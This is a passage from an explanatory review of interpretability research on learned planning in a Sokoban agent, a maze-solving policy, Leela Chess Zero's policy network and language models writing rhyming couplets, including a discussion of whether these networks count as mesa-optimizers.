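If the path channels store the plan, erasing their memory should hurt the agent's performance. Taufeeque and colleagues zeroed the values these channels carried over from the previous step, then let the network recompute them from the current board. This left short-term calculations largely intact but prevented the erased channels from storing a plan. The solve rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they erased the other 37 channels the same way. Because there are more path channels than other channels, they also erased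 random sets of 37 path channels, which cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

They then tested the pruning mechanism on a larger board, where a route growing back from the target ran into a wall. Normally the negative value travelled back along the route and the network found another way. When the researchers made the values at the wall positive, the planned route went through the wall. They repeated the test on 512 levels, using cases where part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% of cases in short-term ones. The short-term figure may be lower because negative values in those channels also come from competition between directions.

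The researchers tested the competition on a level with two equally good routes. One route normally suppressed the other within two steps, but both stayed active when the researchers removed the kernels connecting the two directions.

The mechanism also helps explain why the agent failed zig-zag levels larger than 15×15, however long it computed. Path values fade as a route gets longer, and on a large board the plan didn't extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. As a rough illustration, if each square passes on 80% of the previous value, 3.5% is left after 15 squares. If all the weights were 20% larger, each square would pass on 96%, and 54% would be left.

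Taufeeque and colleagues tried this on the real network. When they multiplied the kernels that maintain and extend the plan by 1.2, without retraining, the network solved zig-zag levels up to 25×25 and a 40×40 level it had failed before. The main text of their paper gives the factor for the 40×40 level as 1.4, but the detailed results report success at 1.2 and show the plan getting stuck in a loop at 1.4. In the rough illustration, a factor of 1.4 would make values grow by 12% at every square, so mistakes would grow too.

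Finally, they examined four more networks trained from different random starting weights. In each, an automatic method found between 28 and 36 channels that tracked boxes or the agent, compared with 38 in the original network. All four also had forward and backward extension kernels, and most showed clear competition between directions. The counts are approximate because the automatic labels only partly agree with the researchers' own, but the basic mechanism doesn't seem to be specific to one training run.

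Taufeeque and colleagues' explanation is incomplete. They can't say how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, although the order of pushes is often what makes Sokoban difficult. Small changes to the board, such as moving the agent by one square, sometimes change the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

### Does it search for an explicit objective?

Thinking time improves the network's description of the board, but that description includes the agent's future moves, and editing them there changes what the agent does. This answers much of the earlier objection that thinking time might improve only the description. The network also rejects routes that run into obstacles. There is therefore good reason to think it meets Bush and colleagues' three conditions for planning: it forms plans, evaluates them by their consequences and acts on them.

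Taufeeque and colleagues go further and conclude that mesa-optimizers exist, with this network as an example. They point to its planning process and to a learned value function (something that scores the available options). In their conference slides, they say more cautiously that they can identify "sort of a value function".

The researchers suggest that the strength of the path values may serve this function. Targets raise these values, obstacles lower them, and competition favours the stronger route. But the values don't measure the return the network was trained to maximise. Each step reduces the agent's return by 0.1, so a value that tracked the return would be lower for longer routes. To test this, the researchers started the network with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and one 7, each two squares short of its target. The network chose the longer route. When the longer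 route had three squares left and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter route.

So the network tends to choose whichever route connects first, though the strength of the connection also has some influence. Shorter routes usually win because they take fewer ticks to build. Favoring the first route to connect is an easily computed proxy for the training objective, much like the proxies Hubinger and colleagues discuss, though it does little harm here.

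The network has no explicit score for length, but it could still be searching. Breadth-first search, a standard algorithm, finds a shortest route without comparing the lengths of finished routes, because it explores outwards one step at a time and stops at the first route it finds. The Sokoban network extends alternatives and prunes dead ends, so it is reasonable to call this a limited form of search. But the alternatives are mostly fragments competing at individual squares, not complete plans, so the network doesn't fit Taufeeque and colleagues' own definition of search well.

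A mesa-optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense also needs an explicitly represented objective. The channels that mark targets are a candidate, since routes start from them. However, they record where the targets are, and no experiment has found a part of the network that compares outcomes, such as a level with three boxes in place and one with all four. The network does estimate its expected return, as its training method requires, but it computes the estimate and the action in parallel from the same final activations, so the estimate can't select the action.

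The network is therefore a strong example of learned planning but a doubtful example of a mesa-optimizer. It qualifies if a tendency to connect boxes to targets, spread across many kernels, counts as an objective. On a stricter reading of "explicitly represented", the evidence is insufficient. The case would be more convincing if researchers could change a separate representation of the goal and the same machinery then planned for the new goal.

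### How much the grid helps

The DRC's design makes this kind of planning unusually easy to learn. It uses the same kernels on every square, so once the network has learned to extend a route by one square, it can do so anywhere on the board. Sokoban suits this design because a push works the same way on every square and affects only nearby ones. The boxes and targets are also obvious places to start planning from.

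The network learned during training to store directions, give walls negative values and make routes compete, none of which its design specifies. Repeated ticks aren't essential either, given the results for the nine-layer DRC and the ResNet. But every network in these experiments, including the ResNet and the Mini PacMan agent, keeps a grid that matches the board. Guez and colleagues' LSTM without a grid did much worse at Sokoban and gained nothing from thinking time. Bush and colleagues accept that their work leaves open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

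### A maze network with movable goals

A network with a grid can also navigate well even though no one has found a plan inside it. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that moves a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. The network has 15 convolutional layers and no memory. In training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 area at the top right. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner, much like the agent in the red-door maze that learned to reach the wrong thing.

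They analysed 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Using three distances, they could predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. One of these, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, helped predict the outcome even after they accounted for walking distance. A planner that considered only the number of steps would ignore it, so the network's choice of destination seems to depend partly on a heuristic based on straight-line distance.

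About halfway through the network, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128, that track the position of the cheese. They replaced the activations in these channels with activations from other mazes. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

They could also redirect the mouse by changing just one of 32,768 activations. Setting one value in a cheese-tracking channel to +5.5 often sent the mouse towards the corresponding part of the maze, though some places were hard to reach this way. Changing all 11 channels worked slightly better, but moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

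This is closer to an adjustable goal than anything found in the Sokoban network, but the edit may change only where the network represents the cheese, not the network's goal. It also doesn't explain how the network uses a location to choose a move. In Sokoban, researchers found arrows along the route and could make the agent take a different route to the same targets, while in the maze they found the destination and could move it. The maze experiments don't test whether the network represents later moves, so they neither show that it plans nor rule it out.

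## Looking inside a network that plays chess

Chess pieces can cross the board in one move, and an opponent replies to each move, so a chess network that looks ahead would need a different mechanism from the Sokoban agent's growing arrows. Researchers have looked for such a mechanism in the policy network of Leela Chess Zero (Leela), which plays strongly even without its usual tree search.

### The network and its teacher

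The version they studied most is a transformer with 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, and roughly 100 million parameters. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so every square has its own list of activations. Attention heads move information between squares, and each head gives every pair of squares a weight that sets how much information passes from one to the other. A single layer can therefore link opposite corners of the board.

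The network scores a move using the final activations of only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands. It then turns the scores into probabilities. Each move takes one forward pass, and no hidden state carries over to the next move.

Leela normally uses this network to guide a search. Starting from the current position, the search repeatedly follows the move a with the highest value of

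Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

P(a) is the network's probability for the move, N(a) is the number of times the search has visited it, and N is the total number of visits to all moves from that position. Q(a) is the average value of the positions the search has reached through the move, and c sets how much the search explores. Suppose c is 2 and the search has made 100 visits. A quiet move has P = 0.8, Q = 0 and 80 visits, while a sacrifice has P = 0.1, Q = 0.9 and 20 visits. The quiet move scores 0.20 and the sacrifice about 1.00, so the search visits the sacrifice next, although the network gave the quiet move a higher probability.

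The share of visits each move receives becomes its training target, π(a). If the sacrifice ends up with 700 of 800 visits, its target is 0.875. Outer training changes the weights to reduce

L = −Σ π(a) log P(a)

Leela's policy network therefore learned from a planner's outputs, whereas the Sokoban agents learned only from reward. Leela's network never received the search tree, so gradient descent still had to find a way to reproduce those outputs in a single forward pass. If the network looks ahead, that is good evidence that look-ahead can happen within a single pass, but much weaker evidence that training on reward alone would produce it.

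### Choosing the puzzles

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Leela's network represents the move it would play after the opponent's reply to its next move. The paper calls this the third move because it counts each player's turn as a move.

Three filters reduced a set of 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move, to 22,500. A puzzle passed only if a tiny network with 390,000 parameters gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of no more than 10%, while Leela's network gave each of them at least 50%. The tiny network also had to give the opponent's reply a fairly high probability.

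Without these filters, the experiments would be hard to interpret. Leela might solve an easy puzzle with a simple heuristic instead of looking ahead. If Leela chose the wrong move, researchers wouldn't know which future move to look for. If the opponent had several good replies, there might be no single third move to look for.

The filters also limit the conclusions to hard tactical positions that Leela solves. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects that Jenner and colleagues found are generally weaker in puzzles without this pattern.

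### One puzzle, step by step

In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn. White then moves a rook from d4 to h4, which is checkmate. A greedy rule that counted pieces would reject the knight move, because White loses a knight and captures no piece in return.

Jenner and colleagues used activation patching to find where the network stores the information that makes this move good. They made an altered board by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They chose alterations that made the winning move bad according to Leela but hardly changed the tiny network's output, so that a shallow heuristic would probably miss the difference. In this puzzle, the altered square is h6. They then ran the network on the original board, replacing the activations at one square in one layer with those from the altered board.

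| Layers | Square where patching does most damage | Role of the square |
|---|---|---|
| Early | h6 | The altered square |
| Middle | h4 | Where the rook will land on the third move |
| Late | g6 | Where the knight lands on the first move |

The importance of h6 and g6 is expected, because the two boards differ only at h6 and the network reads the score of the knight move partly from g6. But h4 is empty and plays no direct part in the knight move, so its importance suggests that the network uses information about the rook's later move.

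The same pattern appears across the dataset. Jenner and colleagues measured the damage in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct first move. Patching the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. As a demanding comparison, they took the largest effect in each puzzle from patching any of the 61 squares other than the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves. These largest effects averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

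### From the later move to the earlier one

If the third move influences the first, information has to travel between their squares. One attention head, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12), often carries it. In 29.8% of puzzles, the head's largest attention weight moves information from the third move's landing square to the first move's, which in the example would be from h4 to g6.

Jenner and colleagues set this one weight to zero and left the head's other 4,095 weights unchanged. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing all the other weights in the head had a much smaller effect. Such a large effect from one weight is striking because the network has about 1.5 million attention weights. In most puzzles the effect was smaller, so this connection either matters less there or has a substitute.

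Other heads seem to compute the consequences of a future move. Their weights match how a particular piece moves, and Jenner and colleagues identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In the example, a rook head could carry information from h4 to the squares that a rook there would attack. Jenner and colleagues tested this by blocking information leaving the third move's landing square in the heads for the relevant piece, except along the link to the square where that piece started. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles that continue beyond the third move. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or a random square, had little effect.

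Finally, they trained a probe to find the third move's landing square. Given the first move's landing square, t, the probe scores each square y by combining the activations h at the two squares:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t) + c

U and V are learned matrices and c is a learned constant. The probe was 92% accurate after layer 12, compared with 15% for probes on a network with random weights. Patching and ablation show that activations at the same square also affect the choice of move.

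### Multi-move patterns

*Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (p.b., 2024) argues that pattern recognition could explain all of this. Leela might have learned a pattern such as "a knight can go to g6 and a rook can reach h4", which would make h4 important even if the network never calculated what happens there. An algorithm should work in unusual positions, whereas patterns have to be learned from many similar examples.

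To test this, p.b. collected composed chess problems, which differ from positions in ordinary games, and kept 1,895 with exactly one winning move. Leela's network found the first move in slightly more than half of them. It did better on longer checkmates than on short ones, the opposite of what p.b. expected from a network that calculates. Even for the mates it solved, the network's estimate of its chance of winning averaged only about 40%, compared with about 30% for those it missed.

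In the comments, Jenner suggested that these problems were so hard that Leela often found the first move by luck. Jenner and colleagues had used the tiny network as a filter partly to avoid this. As p.b. acknowledges, composed problems may also have more surprising first moves when the mate is short.

Jenner and p.b. disagree less than the title of the critique suggests. Jenner thinks it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength and expects most of the network's parameters to store knowledge and patterns. Fixed patterns alone don't easily explain the results from the piece-movement heads, because the network seems to use general information about how a rook moves to assess a rook that isn't on h4 yet. But a pattern detector could use the same heads, and nobody has described the full calculation.

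### Looking further ahead

A general look-ahead mechanism should also work for later moves. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth turns. The evidence is weaker for moves further ahead. Patching the fifth move's landing square has a clear effect in many types of puzzle, but patching the seventh move's has only a small effect. Probes predict the seventh move only slightly better than probes on a random network do.

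Cruz sorted puzzles by which moves land on the same square. Attention head L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures on the square where the player has just moved and the player then moves elsewhere. This can happen on moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 or 5 to 7, and the head responds in all three cases. The network therefore reuses some of the same components regardless of how many moves ahead the pattern occurs, which would be surprising if it had memorised each tactic separately.

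The reuse has limits. L12H12 plays a larger role when the line ends in checkmate, and another head, L12H17, does when it doesn't. In some puzzles L12H12 carries information directly from the fifth move's square to the first's, whereas an ordinary tree search would pass values back through each position in between. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't settle whether the network is planning or using sophisticated pattern matching.

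### More than one line

Search also requires several candidate moves. Cruz looked for puzzles in which Leela gave at least 30% probability to each of two first moves, with a clear continuation after both. Only 609 of about four million puzzles met all the conditions, and the groups in the published patching results contain between 36 and 111 puzzles each.

Patching the third move's landing square in either of the two lines often made the first move of the other more likely. This suggests that the network represents later moves in both lines and that these representations affect its choice of move.

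It is weaker evidence that the network compares the lines, because the probabilities of all legal moves must add up to 1, so anything that lowers the score of B's first move makes A's more likely. If the two moves start at 50% each, lowering B's score by 1 raises A's probability to 73%, even if nothing in the network has compared the two. L12H12 also seems to process the lines separately. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* likewise finds that a newer Leela network runs its calculations for different candidate moves largely in parallel.

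Parallel calculations could still amount to a small search if the network scored each line by the position it leads to and its final step selected the better one. In Filan's interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner describes an informal test that comes closer to showing this. In a few puzzles with two ways to start a mating sequence, interfering with one left the network's estimate of its position high, but interfering with both lowered it sharply. This is expected if the estimate depends on the better of the two options. Jenner and colleagues never tested this systematically, so the evidence for branching is suggestive at best.

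### Solutions that disappear

Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that Leela solves, so they couldn't see what happens when look-ahead points to one move and the network plays another. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek studied such cases in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) by reading out a move after every layer. For each readout, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero and passed the result to the part of the network that scores moves.

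These early readouts can play chess, though not very well. In a tournament, the readout was rated 993 after layer 5, 1082 after layer 10, and 1670 after layer 13. The full network was rated 2268. The preferred move often changes between layers. In one puzzle that the network solves with a knight sacrifice, early layers favour captures, layer 9 favours a queen check that loses the queen, and layer 12 favours a rook move. The final layer gives the sacrifice a probability of 88%.

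In other puzzles, an intermediate layer ranks the right move first, but the network's final output does not. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solves. They counted a puzzle as forgotten only if the full network could find the rest of the winning line when given the first move. Forgotten puzzles also occur in several other Leela networks.

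| | Solved puzzles | Forgotten puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Median probability of the right move after layer 13 | 47% | 26% |
| Median probability of the right move in the final output | 80% | 16% |
| Best probe accuracy for the third move | 90% | 79% |
| Average estimated chance of winning before the right move | 63% | 22% |
| Average estimated chance of winning after the right move | 89% | 76% |

With so many readouts, some could give the right move by luck. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect, and the probe could still read the third move, though less accurately.

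They also tested whether the early solutions came from look-ahead, using 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching indicated look-ahead and the right move was still on top after layer 13. Zeroing the single L12H12 weight between the third and first moves removed the right move from the top in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they zeroed the head's other 4,095 weights. Zeroing a matching weight in layer 13 as well raised the figure to 44.4%. These are minimum estimates because information can also travel by other routes. Look-ahead evidently contributed to many of the lost solutions, but some of the others may have come from heuristics or luck.

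### A preference for safe moves

The lost solutions have something in common. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles the winning line involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that late layers favour safe play. To measure this, they used scores for features such as king safety and threats from Stockfish 8, an older version of the program with evaluation rules that people wrote by hand. For each layer they calculated the average change in a feature c that its preferred moves would cause:

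Δc = Σ P(m) [c(after m) − c(before m)]

If a layer gives 60% to a move that raises king safety by 20 points and 40% to one that lowers it by 10, the weighted average is 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8 points. Early and middle layers leaned towards attacking moves, while late layers gave increasing weight to protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats.

They then steered the network against this preference by finding the direction in its activations that most increased its tendency to reduce the opponent's threats, and pushing the activations after layer 13 the opposite way. They chose the strength of the push using 10,000 general puzzles, where it raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%. With the same push, the network solved 71.7% of the held-out forgotten puzzles. Pushing in random directions had much less effect.

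This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the lost solutions, but it doesn't show that steering only uncovers answers that look-ahead had already found. Nearly all the winning moves in the forgotten puzzles are captures, checks or sacrifices, so a push towards aggressive play would recover some of them anyway. Among the general puzzles, steering solved 62.4% of those that the network had forgotten, but also 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. The higher rate for forgotten puzzles suggests that having an early solution helps, but the successes on puzzles that no layer had solved suggest that part of the gain comes from a general shift towards attacking moves.

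A different method gives a similar result for one position. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* describes a position in which White can give checkmate in one move with the queen. The network assigns that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. The paper traces the checkmate's lower probability to features that give too much weight to defence.

Miłosz and colleagues treat the overridden solutions as a sign that training a network to imitate a search prepares it badly for playing without one. Sandmann and colleagues' later experiments count against this explanation for these puzzles. When they ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, the search put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the right move. Such positions probably never appeared in training, but if they had, the training target would have favoured the solution. More likely,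 the network overgeneralises from ordinary games, where safe moves are usually best.

The late layers improve play overall, since the full network's rating is about 600 points above that of the layer-13 readout. Search also corrects most of the mistakes, though a network that plays without search doesn't get this benefit. Leela solves 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles with eight positions per search and 99.1% with 2,048.

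### Using look-ahead without obeying it

The forgotten puzzles show that finding an algorithm inside a network is not enough to predict its output. In one of them, a mate in two, the network gives the winning move a probability of only 5.8%. Zeroing the L12H12 weight lowers this to 1.0%. Look-ahead therefore still works and influences the output, but other parts of the network outweigh it. A researcher who looked only at the network's output on this puzzle might conclude that it couldn't find the mate.

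Leela's network therefore represents future moves and uses them to choose its present move, at least in many hard tactical positions. This is look-ahead, but the evidence doesn't show that the network runs a general search procedure. No one has found a separate representation of a goal that such a search would use, either.

In Sokoban, researchers planted a different route in the network's memory and the agent followed it. The equivalent test in chess would be to plant a different third move and see whether the network changes its first move to prepare for it. Jenner told Filan that they had no such result. Subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often makes the network play badly, but so do random changes.

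## Looking inside language models for plans

In most text, researchers can't tell in advance which later word a language model would be planning toward. In the chess experiments, they knew which future move to look for because they had the solution to the puzzle. Rhyming couplets are similar in that the first line determines what sound should end the second, but the model still has to find words that lead there and make sense.

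A model could produce a rhyming couplet by improvising, writing a plausible line and looking for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word. It could also choose the last word early and write towards it. The couplet may look the same either way, so researchers have to examine the activations to tell which method the model used.

### A rabbit at the line break

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To trace where "rabbit" came from, they trained a second network to reproduce the output of the model's neurons using 30 million features, many of which respond to something recognisable, such as a word or a sound.

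At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" had already activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise the line rather than plan its rhyme.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit", in which the middle of the line changed as well as the ending. In the original line, the "rabbit" features had promoted the word "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. The couplet therefore meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for planning, because the early representation helped cause both the final word and the words that prepare for it.

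In another test, they suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green" from a different poem. This changed the final word only when done at the line break. They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line ending in "light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme. So the activations at the line break can control a particular word as well as a sound.

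Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, though Anthropic summarised the result for general readers as Claude planning many words ahead. In the other poems, the model may have improvised, or the features the researchers used may have missed the plan. The injections show how the model uses a plan once it has one, but not how often it plans.

A different method gave a similar result in a newer model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Claude Opus 4.6 to describe an activation in words and another to turn the description back into an activation. At the line break after "grab it", the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", converted the original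 and edited descriptions into activations, and pushed the model in the direction of the difference. One resulting line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". This worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, so it didn't reliably give the model a coherent new plan.

### Which models use the line break

Researchers outside Anthropic can't look inside Claude, but they can run similar tests on models with published weights. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested 14 models from three families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, with up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break did clearly better than one at the first word of the second line. For Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest.

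They then used activation patching to test whether the models used this information. In one pair of prompts, the first line ended in "doom" in one prompt and "dread" in the other. They copied activations from the "dread" run into the "doom" run and checked whether the second line rhymed with "dread". The table gives the percentage of lines that switched to the new rhyme when they patched every layer at once.

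| Model | Patching the last word of line one | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme information at the line break. When Ma and Rui patched the line break one layer at a time, the effect peaked at layer 33, where 63% of lines took the new rhyme. This estimate is rough because it comes from only five pairs of prompts (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). Patching the last word worked in early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30, perhaps because the model had by then moved the information to the line break.

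Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 do most of this moving. Patching any one head had no measurable effect, but patching all five at the line break redirected 46% of lines. In a stricter test, Ma and Rui gave the five heads only the changes that came from the last word of the first line. This redirected 57% of lines, about 90% of the peak effect, while randomly chosen heads redirected none.

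The other models can rhyme without storing anything at the line break, because attention gives them access to the sound of "doom" when they generate the rhyme. Probes at the line break still succeed in these models, perhaps because that position passively collects information from nearby words.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan*, reached a compatible result with steering. They tested 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhyme families, such as words in "-ick" and words in "-ain", they averaged the activations over 85 first lines of each kind and added the difference to a new line:

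s = 1.5 × (average for "-ain" lines − average for "-ick" lines)

Adding s at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, but adding it at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

Neither model size nor tokenization can explain this pattern alone. A 9-billion-parameter model uses the line break, while a 70-billion-parameter model doesn't. Gemma models process the comma and the line break as separate tokens, whereas Qwen and Llama models merge them, but the smaller Gemma-3 models still don't use the line break.

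Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation*, looked for the same mechanism in four small models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. When Jacopin injected a word's feature at the line break in Gemma 2 2B, the word became the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, but the end of the line didn't change to rhyme with it. When Jacopin injected "around", a typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", where "out" fits the poem's original rhyme.

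The injected features might have been the wrong ones, so Jacopin also copied the model's entire state at the line break, in every layer, between poems that differed only in the last word of the preceding line. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was copied. The copied states differed, so the line break carried some information about the earlier word, but the model made little or no use of it for the rhyme. Jacopin describes the planning mechanism as "not recovered" in these models and doesn't claim to have refuted the result for Claude.

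### Writing towards the rhyme

Changes in the words leading up to a rhyme are stronger evidence that a model plans the line than a change in the rhyme itself. If a researcher makes the model's internal representation of "brick" at the end of one line resemble that of "brain", the next line will end with a different sound even if the model chooses its rhyme only on reaching the last word.

Maar and colleagues tested these words by removing the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second line, then asking the model to fill in that word. If no plan had shaped the wording of "And stood for years, enduring every", the model should complete it with a word ending in "-ick" no more often than chance. All 23 models chose the original rhyme family more often than chance. Lines that the models had written under steering led to the new rhyme family about as often as ordinary lines led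 to the original one.

In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads account for much of this effect. In one couplet about a brick house, the unsteered model favoured "every trick" over "sun and rain" near the end of the second line, by odds of about 13 to 1. Steering towards "-ain" at the line break changed the odds to about 240 to 1 in favour of "sun and rain". Giving just those two heads their steered activations in an otherwise unsteered model produced odds of about 100 to 1 in favour of "sun and rain". The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but mostly affect the output near the end of the second line. So the model prepares for the rhyme, but perhaps only a few words ahead.

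In a simpler task, the planned word comes almost immediately. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", so a model has to anticipate "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". The smallest models always wrote "a", and only the 14-billion-parameter model usually got "an" right. It had features for "accountant" that were active before it wrote the article. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five when a model had failed made "an" much more likely.

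The "accountant" features work largely through intermediate features that promote an article, rather than through a direct association with "an". When the researchers multiplied the "accountant" features again but froze the model's other features, the effect was much weaker.

Couplets gave a weaker result. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3 models usually start the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that detect the approaching line ending make the model attend back to the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound. When the researchers steered the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. Steering also changed the wording of the second line, but not in a way that made the new rhyme easier to reach.

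In a few of the 14-billion-parameter model's couplets, a feature for a word became active only shortly before the phrase containing it. For example, a feature for "night" became active shortly before the model wrote "in the night". Activating such features in ordinary stories sometimes made the larger models produce whole phrases that led up to the corresponding word.

### Why the studies disagree

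Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is universal in language models with at least a billion parameters, while Hanna and Ameisen find that it's only beginning to emerge at 14 billion. Much of the disagreement comes from their different criteria for success.

| Evidence required | Models that meet it |
|---|---|
| A probe reads the rhyme especially well at the line break | Every Gemma-3 model tested, and the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models |
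| Changing the end of the first line changes the rhyme | Nearly all the open models tested |
| Changing the line break alone changes the rhyme | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Opus 4.6 (about half the time), Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B |
| The words before the rhyme lead up to it | Claude 3.5 Haiku, and all 23 open models by the fill-in test, though the evidence for Qwen3 conflicts |

The results for Qwen3 may conflict because the tests differ. Maar and colleagues remove the first line, so any clue to the rhyme has to come from the wording of the second. Hanna and Ameisen leave the first line in place and steer the model towards the new rhyme while it fills in the last word. This could hide a small contribution from the wording, because the model can still retrieve the rhyme when it reaches the last word. A weakness of the fill-in test is that the average difference between "-ick" and "-ain" lines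 may include their typical subjects as well as their sounds. A line about gloomy weather makes "rain" likely even if the model never planned a rhyme.

The results also depend on the threshold for success. Maar and colleagues steered 23 models between answers such as "eye" and "heart", and the share of "an" and "a" shifted in the expected direction in all of them. A model can shift in this way and still usually choose the wrong article, as Hanna and Ameisen's mid-sized models do. These models have planning features with some influence, but often too few of them are active.

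*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) uses a third, stricter definition. A feature counts as planning only if it promotes a later word and suppressing it changes the next token, changes at least one token between that one and the later word, and removes the later word. On the carrot couplet, Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no feature met these conditions. Features for "habit" mattered only at the last step. This definition would miss a plan that leaves the start of the line unchanged, although in this case manual inspection also suggested that the model was improvising.

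The same model did plan in some programming tasks. To sort pairs by their second element, it had to write a command with a "1" near the end, because Python counts from 0. A feature for "1" was already active just before the model wrote an earlier comma. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed. A model may therefore plan in one task and improvise in another, so it is misleading to classify a whole model as planning or not planning.

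### Committing to a word

Even the clearest couplet result does not show search. Claude 3.5 Haiku represents two possible endings at once, but nobody has found it drafting a line for each and choosing the better one. It might choose "rabbit" simply because carrots are strongly associated with rabbits, then work out a line that leads to that word without comparing it with a line for the other ending.

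This is like a network in the two-door example that settles on the far room and then finds the door that leads there. A planner in Bush and colleagues' sense also has to evaluate its plans by predicting their consequences. One test would be to make "rabbit" hard to lead up to, perhaps by forbidding comparisons and animals in the second line. If the model compares plans, "habit" should become the stronger candidate at the line break, before the model has written any of that line. In experiments so far, researchers have changed the planned word and observed the effect on the line, but haven't tested whether the difficulty of the line can change the planned word.

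These results are also limited evidence about learning to plan from reward, because language models spend the first and longest stage of their training predicting text that people wrote, often with a plan in mind. Hanna and Ameisen note that this stage may even weaken the pressure to plan. If a model fails to predict "an" before "accountant", the training text supplies the "an" anyway, so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. They suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs may create more pressure to plan, because the model does have to continue from its mistakes.

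### When the model writes its reasoning out

All these experiments concern plans held in a model's activations, which Maar and colleagues call implicit plans. A plan is explicit if the model writes it down. Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, and they can use that text as working memory.

A model facing the two doors could write "left: 1 + 0 = 1", then "right: 0 + 5 = 5", and then "go right". Each pass through the network can do a small part of the work and leave its result in the text for later passes to use, so no single pass has to hold both routes and compare them. Similarly, a model could list "rabbit" and "habit", draft a line for each, criticise both drafts and keep the better one. That would be a search in the full sense, even if no layer could carry one out on its own.

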